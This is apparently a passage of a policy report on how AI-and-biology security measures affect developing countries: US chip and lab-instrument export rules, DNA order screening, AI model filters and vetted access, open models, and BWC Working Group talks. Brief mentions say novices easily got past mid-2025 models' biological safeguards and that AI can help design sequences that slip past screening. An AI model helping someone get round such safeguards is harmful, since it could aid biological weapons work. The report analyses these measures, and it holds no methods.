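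The rule that replaced it is narrower but still falls heavily on developing countries. About 40 countries already needed licences, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), and BIS has added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it fears that buyers there will pass chips on to China. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes an exemption for recipients headquartered in the United States, provided the exporter files monthly reports. So an American cloud company in Jakarta can import chips without the licence that an Indonesian university would need.

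Buyers in countries under a US arms embargo face a presumption of denial. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips And Data* (2026) lists Cuba, Haiti, Iran and the Democratic Republic of the Congo among them. Congo, whose foreign minister had asked the Security Council for a larger say in AI two months earlier, is on the list because of the embargo, not because of any finding about its laboratories.

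The new rule also covers rented computing. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre, anywhere in the world, will provide companies from the embargoed countries with more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, citing TechCrunch. A Congolese start-up that rented eight chips in Nairobi would be far below it. But the threshold appears to apply to all such customers combined, and the operator has to find out who owns them. Some operators may find it simpler to turn away every customer from the listed countries.

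Most ordinary biology would fall far below these limits. A researcher can predict a protein's structure with a single chip, but training a large biological model takes hundreds or thousands. The controls would therefore mainly affect a government or company that wanted to build its own model.

Buyers have little recourse. They generally depend on the American supplier to apply for the licence and to appeal if BIS refuses it. Anyone, including a foreign government, can comment on the new rule until 19 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), but BIS does not have to change the rule in response. Bargaining with Washington has worked better for the United Arab Emirates, a member of the Non-Aligned Movement that has much more to offer in return than Niger does. It secured favourable treatment in a separate rule in July 2026, and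 its buyers can now expect approval.

Chip controls therefore support India's complaint about the denial of technology. They are weak evidence that biosecurity is the pretext, because BIS and the lawyers who analysed the 2026 rule say it mainly targets Chinese companies' access to computing.

### Laboratory instruments

A less well-known rule is much closer to what these delegations fear. In *Controls on Certain Laboratory Equipment and Related Technology* (2025), which took effect on 16 January 2025, BIS restricted the most advanced flow cytometers, which measure many characteristics of individual cells, and a type of mass spectrometer that researchers use to study whole proteins.

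BIS was worried about the data these instruments produce. It argued that "countries of concern" could use large, high-quality biological datasets to train AI for military purposes, including human performance enhancement, brain-machine interfaces, new materials "and possibly biological weapons". It also wrote that combining biotechnology with AI could make novel weapons easier to design and use. This is the clearest case of a government citing the combination of AI and biology as a reason to withhold laboratory equipment.

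Whether BIS refuses an export licence depends on the buyer's country. It presumes denial for a group that includes China, Russia, Cuba and Iran, and reviews applications from other arms-embargoed countries, such as Congo and Haiti, case by case. Most developing countries, including India, Kenya and Brazil, can receive the instruments under a licence exception. Their laboratories can also get the know-how for making the instruments if they promise in writing not to pass it on to the restricted countries.

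The rule changed little for Cuba and Iran, since US embargoes already required licences for almost everything. The new burden fell mainly on China and a few smaller countries such as Cambodia. The rule exempts instruments that the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared for medical use. It also does not cover the simpler cytometers that clinics use to count immune cells in people with HIV, because these have far fewer channels than the controlled ones.

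A researcher in Havana could object that the instruments are essential for work on vaccines and cancer, and that BIS offered no evidence that anyone had used such data to make a biological weapon. BIS acknowledged that the instruments can contribute to health, food and agriculture, but it relied on the risk of future misuse. Its decision also rested on a judgement about governments, so a scientist with an impeccable record could do little to change it.

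### Orders for DNA

Many laboratories order custom-made DNA from commercial suppliers. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, whose company is one of these suppliers, describes how they screen orders. The supplier compares each order with sequences from known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, it looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order.

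Most customers who order synthetic DNA will never notice that suppliers screen their orders, and the screening is not based on nationality. Of the biosecurity measures, screening therefore best fits the reply that the rules target a narrow set of uses. According to ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office, the department's guidance asks suppliers to verify that people who receive "sequences of concern" are legitimate.

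The burden could still fall unevenly. A supplier in California can easily confirm that a customer works at a well-known university. It may take longer to verify a customer at a provincial veterinary laboratory in Niger with no website and few publications, though that laboratory may have better reasons than most to study a dangerous animal disease. No supplier appears to publish its refusals or delays by country, so it is unclear how often this happens. An order may also need an export licence if the sequence comes from a pathogen on the Australia Group's lists, in which case the customer's country does matter.

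Few of the rules are compulsory. The White House's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* required federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen orders, which would also affect foreign laboratories working on US grants. President Trump ordered officials in May 2025 to revise or replace the framework. The new policy again covers only federally funded science, as NTI noted in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* A Senate bill that Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026 would require all suppliers to screen, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026).

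Suppliers may refuse more DNA orders as screening methods change. Gammack warns that AI can help people design sequences that work like a known danger without resembling it. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, wrote that the US standard was due to shift from resemblance to function on 13 October 2026, and that officials had not yet issued the guidance they had promised. Predicting what a sequence does is harder than comparing it with known ones. If suppliers are unsure, they will probably question more harmless orders, and customers who struggle to prove who they are will wait longest.

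The strongest argument for screening is that poorer countries need it too. Gammack points out that a supplier that skips the checks may win the order. Someone turned away by one company could then get the same DNA from another. A developing state that let its suppliers skip screening in the name of equal access would put its own people at risk first, especially if it had few laboratories to detect an outbreak. African governments seem to accept the general point, since their Nairobi Declaration supported effective export controls.

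The case is weaker on who writes the rules. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) finds that US market-access requirements may spread screening around the world through economic incentives rather than multilateral diplomacy. A supplier in India or South Africa would adopt American standards to keep American customers. That might happen years sooner than an agreement in Geneva, but the Non-Aligned group has objected to this way of making rules since the 1980s. The paper also recommends aligning US rules with ISO standards, which any national standards body can help write if it can afford to send experts. It mentions the risk of regulatory capture, and established suppliers would gain if the law raised their cheaper rivals' costs.

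### AI models that refuse

OpenAI and Anthropic filter biological requests on their own authority. The filters act on what a user asks, so students in Boston and Dakar should get the same refusal. Most novices in a study by Zhang and colleagues easily got past the safeguards of mid-2025 models, so ordinary biologists probably had little trouble then either. Both companies have since tightened their protections, and nobody appears to have measured how often the current filters block legitimate work in any country.

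Differences between countries arise when the companies make exceptions. When Anthropic introduced its filters in May 2025, it said it could exempt vetted users who needed an exemption for scientific work. That August, OpenAI described a special access programme that would give approved life-science customers a less restricted version of GPT-5. The companies choose these customers and can reject an applicant without answering to any outside body. The vetting probably favours organisations with lawyers, a biosafety committee and an existing contract. It is reasonable to ask about these, but they are scarcer in poor countries.

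No count of the approved institutions by country appears to be public, and the available figures on ordinary use do not measure use in biology. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that India used Claude at about 27% of the rate expected if use were proportional to working-age population. Indonesia's figure was 36% and Nigeria's 20%. These gaps mostly reflect income, internet access and the kinds of work people do, but they suggest that few of the scientists with special access will be in countries like Nigeria.

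In 2025 neither company offered its models in China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Russia. These exclusions come from sanctions and the companies' views of those governments, so a Cuban vaccine researcher is denied access before any biological filter applies.

The Indian Express reported that Hugging Face used a less restricted Chinese model to defend itself against the July cyberattack. A filter might similarly hinder a virologist during an outbreak by blocking her questions about the virus she was trying to contain. Nobody in the Security Council is reported to have described such a case. Hugging Face also had engineers who could quickly switch to another model, which a district laboratory might not have.

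If a scientist can switch to an open model after a refusal, the loss may be modest, since the open Chinese model Kimi K3 was not far behind the leading American models on Benchling's laboratory test. But an attacker could switch too, so open models make refusals less useful against weapons as well as less harmful to poor countries.

### Open models and biological data

Proposals to restrict open models could harm developing countries more than any existing measure, because these countries can turn to open models when other suppliers refuse them. *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* came out of a dialogue run by INHR, a Geneva-based organisation, and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It recommends that governments consider when it might be right to limit access to the code, training data and weights of open models with dangerous capabilities,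 such as the weights of certain models trained on large volumes of sensitive biological data.

The wording is cautious, and the document covers only risks that could have a global impact. The 15 organisations that endorsed it are not all Northern. They include the United Services Institute of India, four organisations from mainland China and one with offices in Guinea and Switzerland. But the dialogue's participants came from 13 countries, none of them in Africa or Latin America, and India and China were the only developing countries.

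A scientist who downloads a model can run it on a university computer, keep using it when the internet fails, and adapt it to a local crop or disease without asking anybody. She also keeps it if a company changes its terms or a government imposes sanctions. Access through a company's servers provides none of these benefits, although it helps the company spot misuse. Cassidy Nelson, who spoke on the panel UNIDIR published, would count server access as assistance under Article X, partly because it avoids releasing sensitive weights.

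Some developers already limit what their open models learn. The Arc Institute excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from the training data for Evo 2, a model that analyzes and generates DNA sequences. This makes the model less useful to someone who wants to make a dangerous virus, but also to a plant scientist studying the viruses that attack cassava, a staple food for hundreds of millions of Africans. A group in a rich country might train a replacement, but most African universities could not afford to.

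Limits on data would be especially sensitive because much of the data on dangerous pathogens comes from poorer countries. Indonesia stopped sharing samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus with the World Health Organization's network around the start of 2007, after it learned that a foreign company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might not be able to afford. If governments restricted the genetic data of such viruses to vetted institutions, ministries in the countries where the samples were collected would want to know whether their laboratories qualified.

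### The record of refusals

Few denied transfers under the BWC are documented because Australia Group members keep their refusals confidential, and there is no public register. The best-known grievances tend to have causes other than the fear of weapons.

In April 2020, Cuban officials said that two Swiss ventilator makers had stopped supplying Cuba after an American company bought both firms. The reason was the US embargo. A year later, the head of the Serum Institute of India publicly asked President Biden to lift what he called an embargo on raw materials for vaccines. Washington was giving American manufacturers priority but denied that it had banned exports. Both episodes support the complaint that poorer countries depend on suppliers who can cut them off, but no supplier in either case suggested that the goods might end up in a biological weapon.

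One of the few public figures comes from the US rule on laboratory instruments, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expected to add about 1,170 licences a year. BIS did not estimate how many applications it would refuse. Even a full count of refusals would miss some of the harm, because a company that declines to quote a price to avoid the paperwork creates no government record, and the buyer may never learn why.

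The lack of records does not prove that refusals are rare, because the people who hold the figures are mostly the ones who refuse.

### Where the fear is justified

The 2025 rule on laboratory instruments most clearly supports the fear that biosecurity measures restrict developing countries' access to technology. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the restrictions by country and cited AI and possible biological weapons among its reasons. But most developing countries remain free to buy the instruments, so a delegation from Kenya or Brazil would have trouble arguing that the rule harms its own country.

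The claim that biosecurity measures restrict developing countries' access to technology is weakest for the screening of DNA orders. The checks concern a small share of orders, and the countries that might face some delays would also be among the worst hit by an attack. Their legitimate complaint is that they have had little part in writing the standards. Exporters could fix this without weakening any checks.

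Of the biosecurity measures, vetted access to unfiltered AI models could become the most serious problem for developing countries as the models improve. If the unfiltered versions turn out to speed up vaccine and drug research, a few companies will decide who can use a valuable research tool. There are no figures yet to show whether vetting shuts out developing countries. OpenAI and Anthropic could provide them by publishing the number of applications and approvals by country, which would not tell an attacker anything useful.

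The chip rules show how controls can grow. BIS added five countries in one step, can designate more, and has warned governments that they may face import restrictions if they tolerate evasion. Yet the same rule removed the control on model weights, so controls have not tightened in every area. A government worried about future denials should probably pay closest attention to open models. States have mostly not restricted them so far, but if the United States and China both did, no alternative supplier would remain.

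## The Working Group talks as a test of linking security and cooperation

Since 2023 the Working Group has been negotiating roughly what the Non-Aligned group always wanted, a single text that advances both security measures and peaceful cooperation. Its members have had to design one body to monitor new science and another to help states use it, under a rule that lets any delegation block both. Among negotiations, these talks offer the best evidence of how developing states might treat a proposal on AI and biology. That evidence is still indirect, because delegates have argued mostly about money, seats and export licences, and AI came up chiefly in Meyer's opening remarks in August 2026.

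### The 2022 mandate and the matching pair

The draft report of the BWC Working Group reproduces the mandate that the review conference gave the group. The mandate covers seven topics, with cooperation under Article X first and science second. The others are transparency, compliance and verification, national implementation, help for a state under attack, and the treaty's institutions and finances. The mandate allows "possible legally-binding measures", but it also requires that measures support cooperation and economic development, "avoiding any negative impacts". A delegation that dislikes a security proposal can therefore object that the proposal would hold back development, without having to show that it breaches the treaty. The mandate does not require that cooperation measures leave security unharmed, though Article III still applies to them.

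In two further decisions, the conference chose to develop a cooperation mechanism and a science mechanism. It ended both decisions with the same sentence, asking the Working Group to recommend how to establish the mechanisms. The group had 15 working days a year for four years. The conference urged it to finish before the end of 2025, but it did not.

Delegates have drafted the mechanisms for scientific advice and cooperation to match. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), Guthrie's reports on the February talks, attributes this to some delegates' view that the two need equal prominence in the package. In August, delegates reordered paragraphs so that the two decisions would mirror each other. Because nothing is agreed until everything is agreed, a government that mainly wants scientific advice has to accept the cooperation body to get it, and vice versa.

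The two interests overlap more than the pairing implies. The International Science Council (2025), a worldwide body of scientific organisations, argues that a standing mechanism would give timely advice to all parties "regardless of their national science, technology and innovation resources". Niger has far fewer people to consult about AI and biology than the United States, which can ask its own agencies. In recommendations published by UNIDIR (2026), the researcher Sana Zakaria proposes that the mechanism's findings on AI-enabled design tools inform voluntary cooperation under Article X. A state could then ask for help with a weakness the findings revealed.

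### How the science mechanism would work

The larger of its two bodies, the Review Group, would be open to all parties. Governments would name experts to it, and a government without an expert at a meeting could send an observer. By August 2026 the draft gave the group four days a year in Geneva, more than the one day CBW Events had earlier expected. The group would discuss topics set by the five-yearly review conference and any others that states approved.

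The smaller body, the Reporting Committee, would meet twice a year for three days and write the reports. In February delegates agreed on "up to 25" members. Under the procedure then gaining support, states would nominate candidates, the mechanism's chair would consult them and compile a list, and the review conference would adopt it as a package. With 189 parties, only about one state in eight could have a national on the committee. Guthrie pointed out that the chair would have to compile the first list before the conference that creates the mechanism had met. The first round will probably need a special arrangement.

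Members would serve as individuals, and most delegations wanted them to declare conflicts of interest. Meyer asked whether the expert or the government that nominated them would be to blame if the expert lied. According to the United Nations' *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*, an automatic transcript of the session on 18 August, India suggested making declarations voluntary, and Panama answered that this could undermine the mechanism. Declarations would matter for AI because many experts on the most capable models work for the companies that sell them.

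Delegates also disagreed about how often the scientists should report. Russia argued that Article XII of the treaty leaves reviews of science to the review conference. Britain replied that saving up five annual reports "seriously undermines the value of that scientific advice". Panama observed that nobody would wait five years to approve a cooperation project, and Niger suggested yearly reports and a consolidated one before each conference. The next day a small group led by Pakistan agreed on much the same solution, with annual reports through the Review Group and a five-year compilation.

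The mechanism could also set up temporary working groups on particular subjects, normally with 60 days' notice, and AI would be an obvious choice. In February delegates agreed to pay for the Reporting Committee's experts from the dues that all parties owe, which addresses the earlier worry about donors paying for travel. Temporary groups could draw on both dues and donations, so a wealthy government could still help fund work on the subject it cared about most.

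### How the cooperation mechanism would work

The cooperation mechanism would also have two bodies, an Advisory Group where all parties could discuss Article X and a small Steering Group to oversee the work. The draft encourages states to tell the Advisory Group every two years how they carry out the article. Delegates spent much of one August morning on this sentence because earlier conferences had written "biannually", which can mean twice a year or every two years. The treaty's support unit reported that very few states had sent such information at any interval.

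The two mechanisms differ most in their funding. India reminded delegates that talks on the trust fund began with the idea of paying for it from dues and moved to voluntary contributions in search of consensus. Projects for developing countries would thus depend on what donors chose to give, while experts who warn about new science would have a secure budget. For the Non-Aligned group, which calls cooperation part of compliance, this is a large concession.

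Outside the mechanism, the October 2025 draft recommended an international laboratory network for the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge. The network would arrange partnerships between institutes and training in detecting disease and handling biological materials securely. This one measure would serve both security and cooperation, and the disputes of the following August were about other paragraphs.

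### AI in the draft report

The science section of the October 2025 draft calls on states to remain vigilant about "emerging and converging technologies", share their thinking on opportunities and risks, and use foresight methods for early warning. It says states should also consider their national circumstances when developing measures against "the possible intentional misuse of biology" arising from such technologies. The section does not name AI. All of these provisions could apply to it, but each government would decide what to do.

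The support unit circulated the seventh and latest revision of the August text on 27 August 2026. Guthrie's reports on the two 2026 sessions record no dispute over wording on AI. The science mechanism's terms of reference introduce its list of areas to monitor with "inter alia" (among other things), so members could take up AI even if a version of the list omitted it.

The draft's general wording helps states agree, but it also means no delegation has had to accept or reject the warning that AI could enable biological weapons. The draft is therefore good evidence that developing states will support regular scientific review in exchange for a cooperation body, but almost no evidence of how they would respond to a text on AI models.

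### Where delegations stood in August

| Question | In favour | Against | Position after the August session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust-fund money from outside the treaty's membership | Netherlands and all others who spoke in plenary | United States | Not agreed |
| Naming Article X in the rule on national transfer controls | China, Iran | Côte d'Ivoire, France, Germany, Tunisia, Uganda | Partly agreed |
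| "Equitable geographical representation" among the experts | Algeria, China, Cuba, Iran, Niger, Panama, South Africa, Thailand | United States | Not agreed |
| A reference to the Tianjin biosecurity guidelines | China, Russia | United States | No settlement reported |
| Yearly science reports | Britain, France, Germany, Panama, Singapore, South Korea, United States | Russia, Iran | Agreed, with a five-year compilation |

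Iran and Russia have persistently objected in recent sessions, but their priorities differ, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*. Iran mostly wants technology transfer and an end to sanctions, and considers anything short of a legally binding agreement insufficient. Russia wants lists of pathogens and equipment, and quantities that inspectors could use to judge compliance. Most Western governments reject quantities as a test because the treaty bans agents based on their purpose.

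In August, Russia also withheld formal approval of several paragraphs on the science mechanism until other delegations approved a paragraph elsewhere in the draft. Meyer told the Russian delegate that he thought only Russia was taking this position. But the United States was also alone on some questions, disagreeing with its European allies over the trust fund and with most delegations over representation.

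Developing states did much of the brokering. In February, Husham Ahmed of Pakistan found wording for four linked paragraphs on assistance that he said would leave everyone "equally unhappy", and delegates adopted them as a package. The same week, diplomats from Canada and the Philippines settled a paragraph on the trust fund. In August, Peru's delegation secured full agreement on the transparency section after both Iran and the United States had asked for more time. African states have also coordinated more. Nigeria began delivering statements for them in 2023, according to BWPP (2023), the project that publishes Guthrie's reports.

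### Who may give to the trust fund

The Netherlands wanted the fund to accept money from donors that are not states parties, above all the European Union. Its delegates said a separate Dutch contribution was unlikely if the EU could not contribute. The United States objected to accepting such money. CBW Events reported that Washington had not made its concerns clear and appeared to have changed its policy.

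A second dispute was over how much influence donors would get. Under the February draft, a state that gave more than 10% of the fund's annual target could observe the Steering Group, while any other donor, such as the EU, would need to give more than 20%. Some delegates thought this gave funders too much influence. Others feared that donors would give less if they could not see how the fund spent the money. The North was also divided, with France and Sweden taking different positions. India suggested that outside donors join the Advisory Group instead, which would keep the Steering Group small.

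Canada and South Africa tried to find a compromise. On the last day, South Africa's delegate told the plenary that they had not found consensus and would continue before December, according to the United Nations transcript.

### Sanctions and refused transfers

Meyer at first kept unilateral coercive measures out of the plenary and asked India, later joined by Norway, to look for wording. India's delegates borrowed language that states had already accepted at BWC review conferences and in the Chemical Weapons Convention, hoping that no government would object to it.

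One part of the proposal called on states to keep their national rules on transfers consistent with the treaty's objectives and provisions. The United Nations (2026) transcript for 20 August records that the United States wanted to add that national controls are "important to prevent the proliferation of biological weapons". China responded by asking that the rules be consistent with Article X specifically. Iran agreed and also wanted to mention export control regimes.

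Uganda's delegate objected that China's wording limited the rule to Article X. Foreign teams who came to help with a suspected attack might be working under Article VII, so the rule might not cover the equipment they brought. Côte d'Ivoire and Tunisia asked to restore the original text, and Tunisia's delegate pointed out that transfers also involve Article III. All three countries belong to the Non-Aligned Movement, but their position on this point was closer to that of France and Germany than to Iran's.

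Delegates found it harder to agree on what the Advisory Group should do about refused sales. India proposed letting states discuss "opportunities and obstacles" in the group and submit national reports, but the group could not rule on a refusal. Australia wanted "challenges" in place of "obstacles". The choice matters because an obstacle may be something another government has created, whereas a challenge need not be anyone's fault. Cuba, Belarus and Iran would accept both words but not the removal of "obstacles". India's text said the group "should" report on the subject, while Germany and the United States preferred "may" and Iran preferred "will".

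India's delegate named the United States, France, Australia, Italy and Germany on one side of these consultations, and Cuba, Iran, Belarus and China on the other. This dispute comes closest to the familiar North-South divide, though Belarus and China are hardly typical of the South. By the end of the session, delegates had agreed on a paragraph recalling what earlier review conferences had said about restrictions on transfers, and on one of its two sub-paragraphs. They had not agreed on the Advisory Group's role.

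### Seats for experts and the Tianjin guidelines

Under the draft, experts would be chosen "with due reflection of" a fair geographical spread, which Niger's delegate called a "best effort formulation". In its amendment, Niger asked for the committee's membership to reflect equitable representation, a result that states could check. The US delegate opposed both this language and the adjacent reference to gender balance, and gave no reason in that exchange. Iran supported Niger on geography but preferred "equal opportunities" for men and women to "gender balance", the phrase that Cuba, South Africa and Panama wanted.

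Pakistan offered a compromise on the last day, but Spain, Panama, Uganda, Cuba and Togo thought it gave up too much. Uganda's delegate, whose country often faces epidemics, said he would be "shocked" if experts met to discuss matters affecting Uganda without representation. Panama's delegate argued that Latin America, Africa and Europe have different vulnerabilities. If the committee ever advises on AI, its membership will determine whether developing states' complaint that standards are written elsewhere also applies inside the BWC.

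The Tianjin biosecurity guidelines are voluntary principles for scientists' codes of conduct. They grew out of a paper that China and Pakistan submitted in 2016. According to a United Nations document, Tianjin University then developed them with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in the United States and the InterAcademy Partnership. In the October 2025 draft, states would "welcome" the guidelines as one useful model.

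In August the United States proposed deleting the sentence, and Russia objected. China's delegates recalled that an earlier text had "endorsed" the guidelines and said they could accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge". Iran, which often sides with China, suggested the weaker phrase "take note". Nobody is reported to have criticised the guidelines' content. They require little of any government, so the dispute looks more like one over credit for China than over biosecurity.

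### Verification and the American AI proposal

Delegates broadly agree that the 2027 review conference should create a new working group on compliance and verification. This would leave the legally binding system that the Non-Aligned group has wanted since 2001 to further talks. In February the United States proposed that the new group look only at Articles I and II, which contain the ban and the duty to destroy existing weapons. Many delegations resisted, some because they want verification to cover Article X too, and others because the ban on transfers in Article III also matters for compliance. In August the United States raised questions about the phrase "legally-binding".

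In September 2025, President Trump promised the General Assembly an AI system to verify the treaty, which seems to fit poorly with this caution. He did not explain how it would work. A Kremlin spokesman welcomed the idea within days, but Guthrie's reports on the February and August 2026 sessions do not mention the United States presenting it to the Working Group. Without a text, other delegations had nothing to negotiate, so it is hard to say how the Non-Aligned group would respond.

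India has proposed a standard by which delegations could judge an AI verification system. In August its delegates suggested that states implement any verification arrangement in an "equal and non-discriminatory manner for all states parties". CBW Events does not report India connecting this to AI, but the wording would apply. If an AI system compared states' laboratory reports with trade records, scientific papers and satellite images, countries that publish little or report late might look suspicious for reasons unrelated to weapons. A government accused on that basis would want to see the data, challenge the result, and know who trained and ran the system. An American system might meet India's standard if all parties had that access. If only Washington could see how the system reached its results, it would resemble the arrangement behind export refusals.

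By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed on almost all the sub-paragraphs about what the new working group might discuss, but they had not resolved whether the arrangements it considers could be legally binding.

### What remains for December

Delegates had agreed on about half of the draft by the end of the December 2025 session, according to CBW Events, and on about three-quarters by mid-February. At the end of the August session, the support unit reported that 93.5% of the text had at least informal approval. That figure measures the amount of text, so it is a poor guide to how hard the rest will be to agree on. Meyer told delegates he had no doubt that some of them would reopen agreed paragraphs in December.

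When the session closed on 21 August 2026, delegates had not settled the trust fund, the Advisory Group's role, geographical representation, the role of consensus in the new bodies, or the powers of the annual meeting of states parties. The last two issues are linked. Some delegates think consensus is the basis of multilateral work, while others worry that it would give every government a veto over the mechanisms. If the review conference could not agree on a list of experts, for instance, the science mechanism might have to wait five years, unless the annual meeting could decide instead. The 2017 annual meeting did something similar when it adopted a work programme after the 2016 review conference had failed to agree on one.

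The annual meeting on 14 to 16 December 2026, right after the Working Group's last planned session, will set the dates of the 2027 review conference. Even if the Working Group succeeded completely in December, it would only produce recommendations, which the review conference would have to adopt by consensus. Governments would then need time to name their experts, so the science mechanism would probably not produce any reports, on AI or other subjects, before 2028.

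### If the talks fail

Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 review conference, warned on his last working day in Geneva that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". He said states would return to their position in 2021, before they had put verification back on the agenda. He remained optimistic about December. Guthrie doubts that many governments would pay for another four years of talks after a failure.

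Some individual delegates have begun to ask whether another forum could do part of the work. Guthrie thinks the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons in war, would be the obvious choice. Its scope would cover investigations of alleged use and the scientific advice they require. It has no equivalent of Article X, so a science body would not need a cooperation body to balance it.

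This would remove the condition that has made the talks so slow, which would suit a government that mainly wants scientific advice. Developing states would lose much of the leverage that produced the cooperation mechanism. They would have good reason to see this as confirmation that others wanted the security half of the bargain all along, and those that belong to the Protocol could try to bring their demands with them.

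The Protocol is also badly suited to the AI biorisk warning. It covers the use of weapons in war but not their development or possession, where an AI model would be most likely to help. Unlike Article IV of the BWC, it does not require governments to control private persons. Advice given under it might help investigators work out whether someone had used an AI-designed agent in a war, but would offer little on preventing a novice or a scientist from making one.

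## Framings and benefits that could win developing countries' support

A government that raised its worries about AI under the Geneva Protocol would avoid the demand for cooperation, but would probably lose the support of many states that make that demand. To win their support for a measure on AI and biology, it would do better to start with what they have asked for.

### What delegations have asked for

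In the Nairobi Declaration, African governments asked for help with laboratories, disease surveillance and rapid response, and wanted recipients' needs to guide what donors provide. Thailand asked the Security Council for technology transfer. Congo and Pakistan wanted to help write the rules, and Saudi Arabia wanted developers to explain what their systems can do. According to Shearer and colleagues, such requests in the BWC stem from complaints that richer states cooperate too little, fail to meet particular needs, especially for new biotechnology, and block transfers with export controls and sanctions.

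The reports of these meetings do not mention any delegation asking for DNA screening software or free use of an AI model, which foundations and AI companies could easily give. Outsiders may not know what else to offer. Since 2012, BWC members have been able to post offers of help and requests for it in a shared database. Anyone can read the offers, but only member states can read the requests, partly because a request can reveal a weakness. An AI company therefore could not see a request from Niger, for example.

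An offer is more likely to meet these requests if the recipient can choose it, count on it for several years and challenge a refusal.

### Five ways to describe the danger

Amodei and the British government have mainly warned that AI could give malicious people new abilities. Developing states readily agree that terrorists must not obtain biological weapons, as the yearly consensus on India's counter-terrorism resolution shows. But when the subject was AI, Dar and Wagner responded with concerns about exclusion and unequal power. The claim that AI could help novice terrorists is also a weak basis for a long-term agreement, because one more laboratory trial could undercut it.

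A broader framing covers every biological risk, including natural outbreaks. Khotcholava wants BWC measures to cover the full range of threats, and the Non-Aligned group has long addressed disease and weapons in the same statements. This approach worked after the protocol talks collapsed, when BWC members devoted their 2004 and 2009 expert meetings partly to disease surveillance, a subject on which exporting and importing states could both find something to support. A laboratory that can identify an unusual virus is useful wherever the virus came from. But the WHO already works on natural outbreaks with far more money, and a BWC that tried to cover all disease could neglect the ban on weapons.

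Laboratory safety has attracted support from both sides too. The World Health Assembly adopted a resolution on managing biological risks in laboratories in 2024, and Chinese and American institutions helped develop the Tianjin guidelines. Even so, the United States proposed deleting the reference to those guidelines from the BWC draft. A larger problem is that most new duties would fall on countries with poorly equipped laboratories, and few on countries that build AI models. In the recommendations published by UNIDIR, Cassidy Nelson proposes extending voluntary codes of conduct to AI engineers, who often have no biosecurity training. This would correct some of the imbalance.

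"Health security" sounds more cooperative, but Brazilian diplomats objected to the phrase at the WHO in 2008 because governments had not agreed on its meaning. Some public health scholars suspected it meant protecting rich countries from poor countries' diseases. Britain has recently tried a more inclusive version. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ed Miliband listed biosecurity among the risks for Britain's G20 presidency and promised to "seize potential for the Global South and Global North alike". He offered testing expertise and global standards, but the published remarks include no offer of money or equipment for countries without AI companies.

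The framing closest to the Non-Aligned group's own position is equal obligations for all states, including those that produce AI. Guatemala came close to it in 2025 by suggesting a red line against AI that helps create weapons of mass destruction. President Trump seemed to move in the same direction that week by promising a verification system "that everyone can trust", as Foreign Policy Blogs' *At the U.N., Trump Proclaims Strong Will to Lead Global Fight* (2025) reports. But he also spoke of an American-led effort to "enforce" the Biological Weapons Convention, which would put one government in charge of judging the others. Equal obligations may win support from Niger and Pakistan but not from the United States, which has the most advanced models and has since rejected global AI regulation.

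There is some evidence that experts from rival countries can agree on duties for AI producers. The INHR/CNAS dialogue's recommendations, which Chinese and Indian organisations endorsed, include mandatory safety tests for the most dangerous capabilities and avoid "unduly limiting" technology. The recommendations on international cooperation cover scientific advice and information about threats, but not technology transfer, which the African governments treated as part of the same subject.

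The best combination is probably equal duties on weapons and practical help with outbreaks of any origin. Terrorism would still belong in the text as a reason for national laws. But after four earlier bargains, diplomats who have worked on Article X for decades would pay more attention to the budget than to the preamble.

### Nuclear and chemical promises

Under Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states that gave up nuclear weapons kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and all parties agreed to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) fulfils much of that promise through projects in cancer treatment, crop breeding and water management in about 150 countries and territories. In 2020 it supplied virus testing equipment to more than 120 countries, and it has since run a programme to help laboratories detect diseases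 that pass from animals to people.

Contributions to the IAEA's cooperation fund are voluntary, but member states agree on a yearly target, around €90 million in the early 2020s, and each has a suggested share. They have generally paid about 90% of the target or more. This arrangement is much more dependable than an open appeal for donations, though governments can still stop paying.

Critics fault the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's bargain for opposite reasons. Many Non-Aligned states say that suppliers restrict technology more than the treaty requires. They also object that in 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group opened trade to India, which had never joined the treaty. Members that had accepted its limits could ask what they had gained by joining. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann argued in 2009 that countries that received civilian nuclear help became more likely to start weapons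 programmes. Sharing biological technology may carry a similar risk, because the same skills serve medicine and weapons, though he studied governments rather than lone attackers.

Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention contains a stronger promise. Parties may not maintain restrictions among themselves that are incompatible with the treaty and impede peaceful trade in chemicals or chemical knowledge. As negotiations ended in 1992, Australia, speaking for the Australia Group, told the other delegations that the group's members would review their export controls "with the aim of removing" them for states that fully complied with the treaty.

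The controls are still in place more than thirty years later, so importing states that had hoped inspections would replace them are now subject to both. Exporters can reply that they promised only a review, that compliance is hard to judge, and that Syria used chemical weapons after joining the treaty in 2013.

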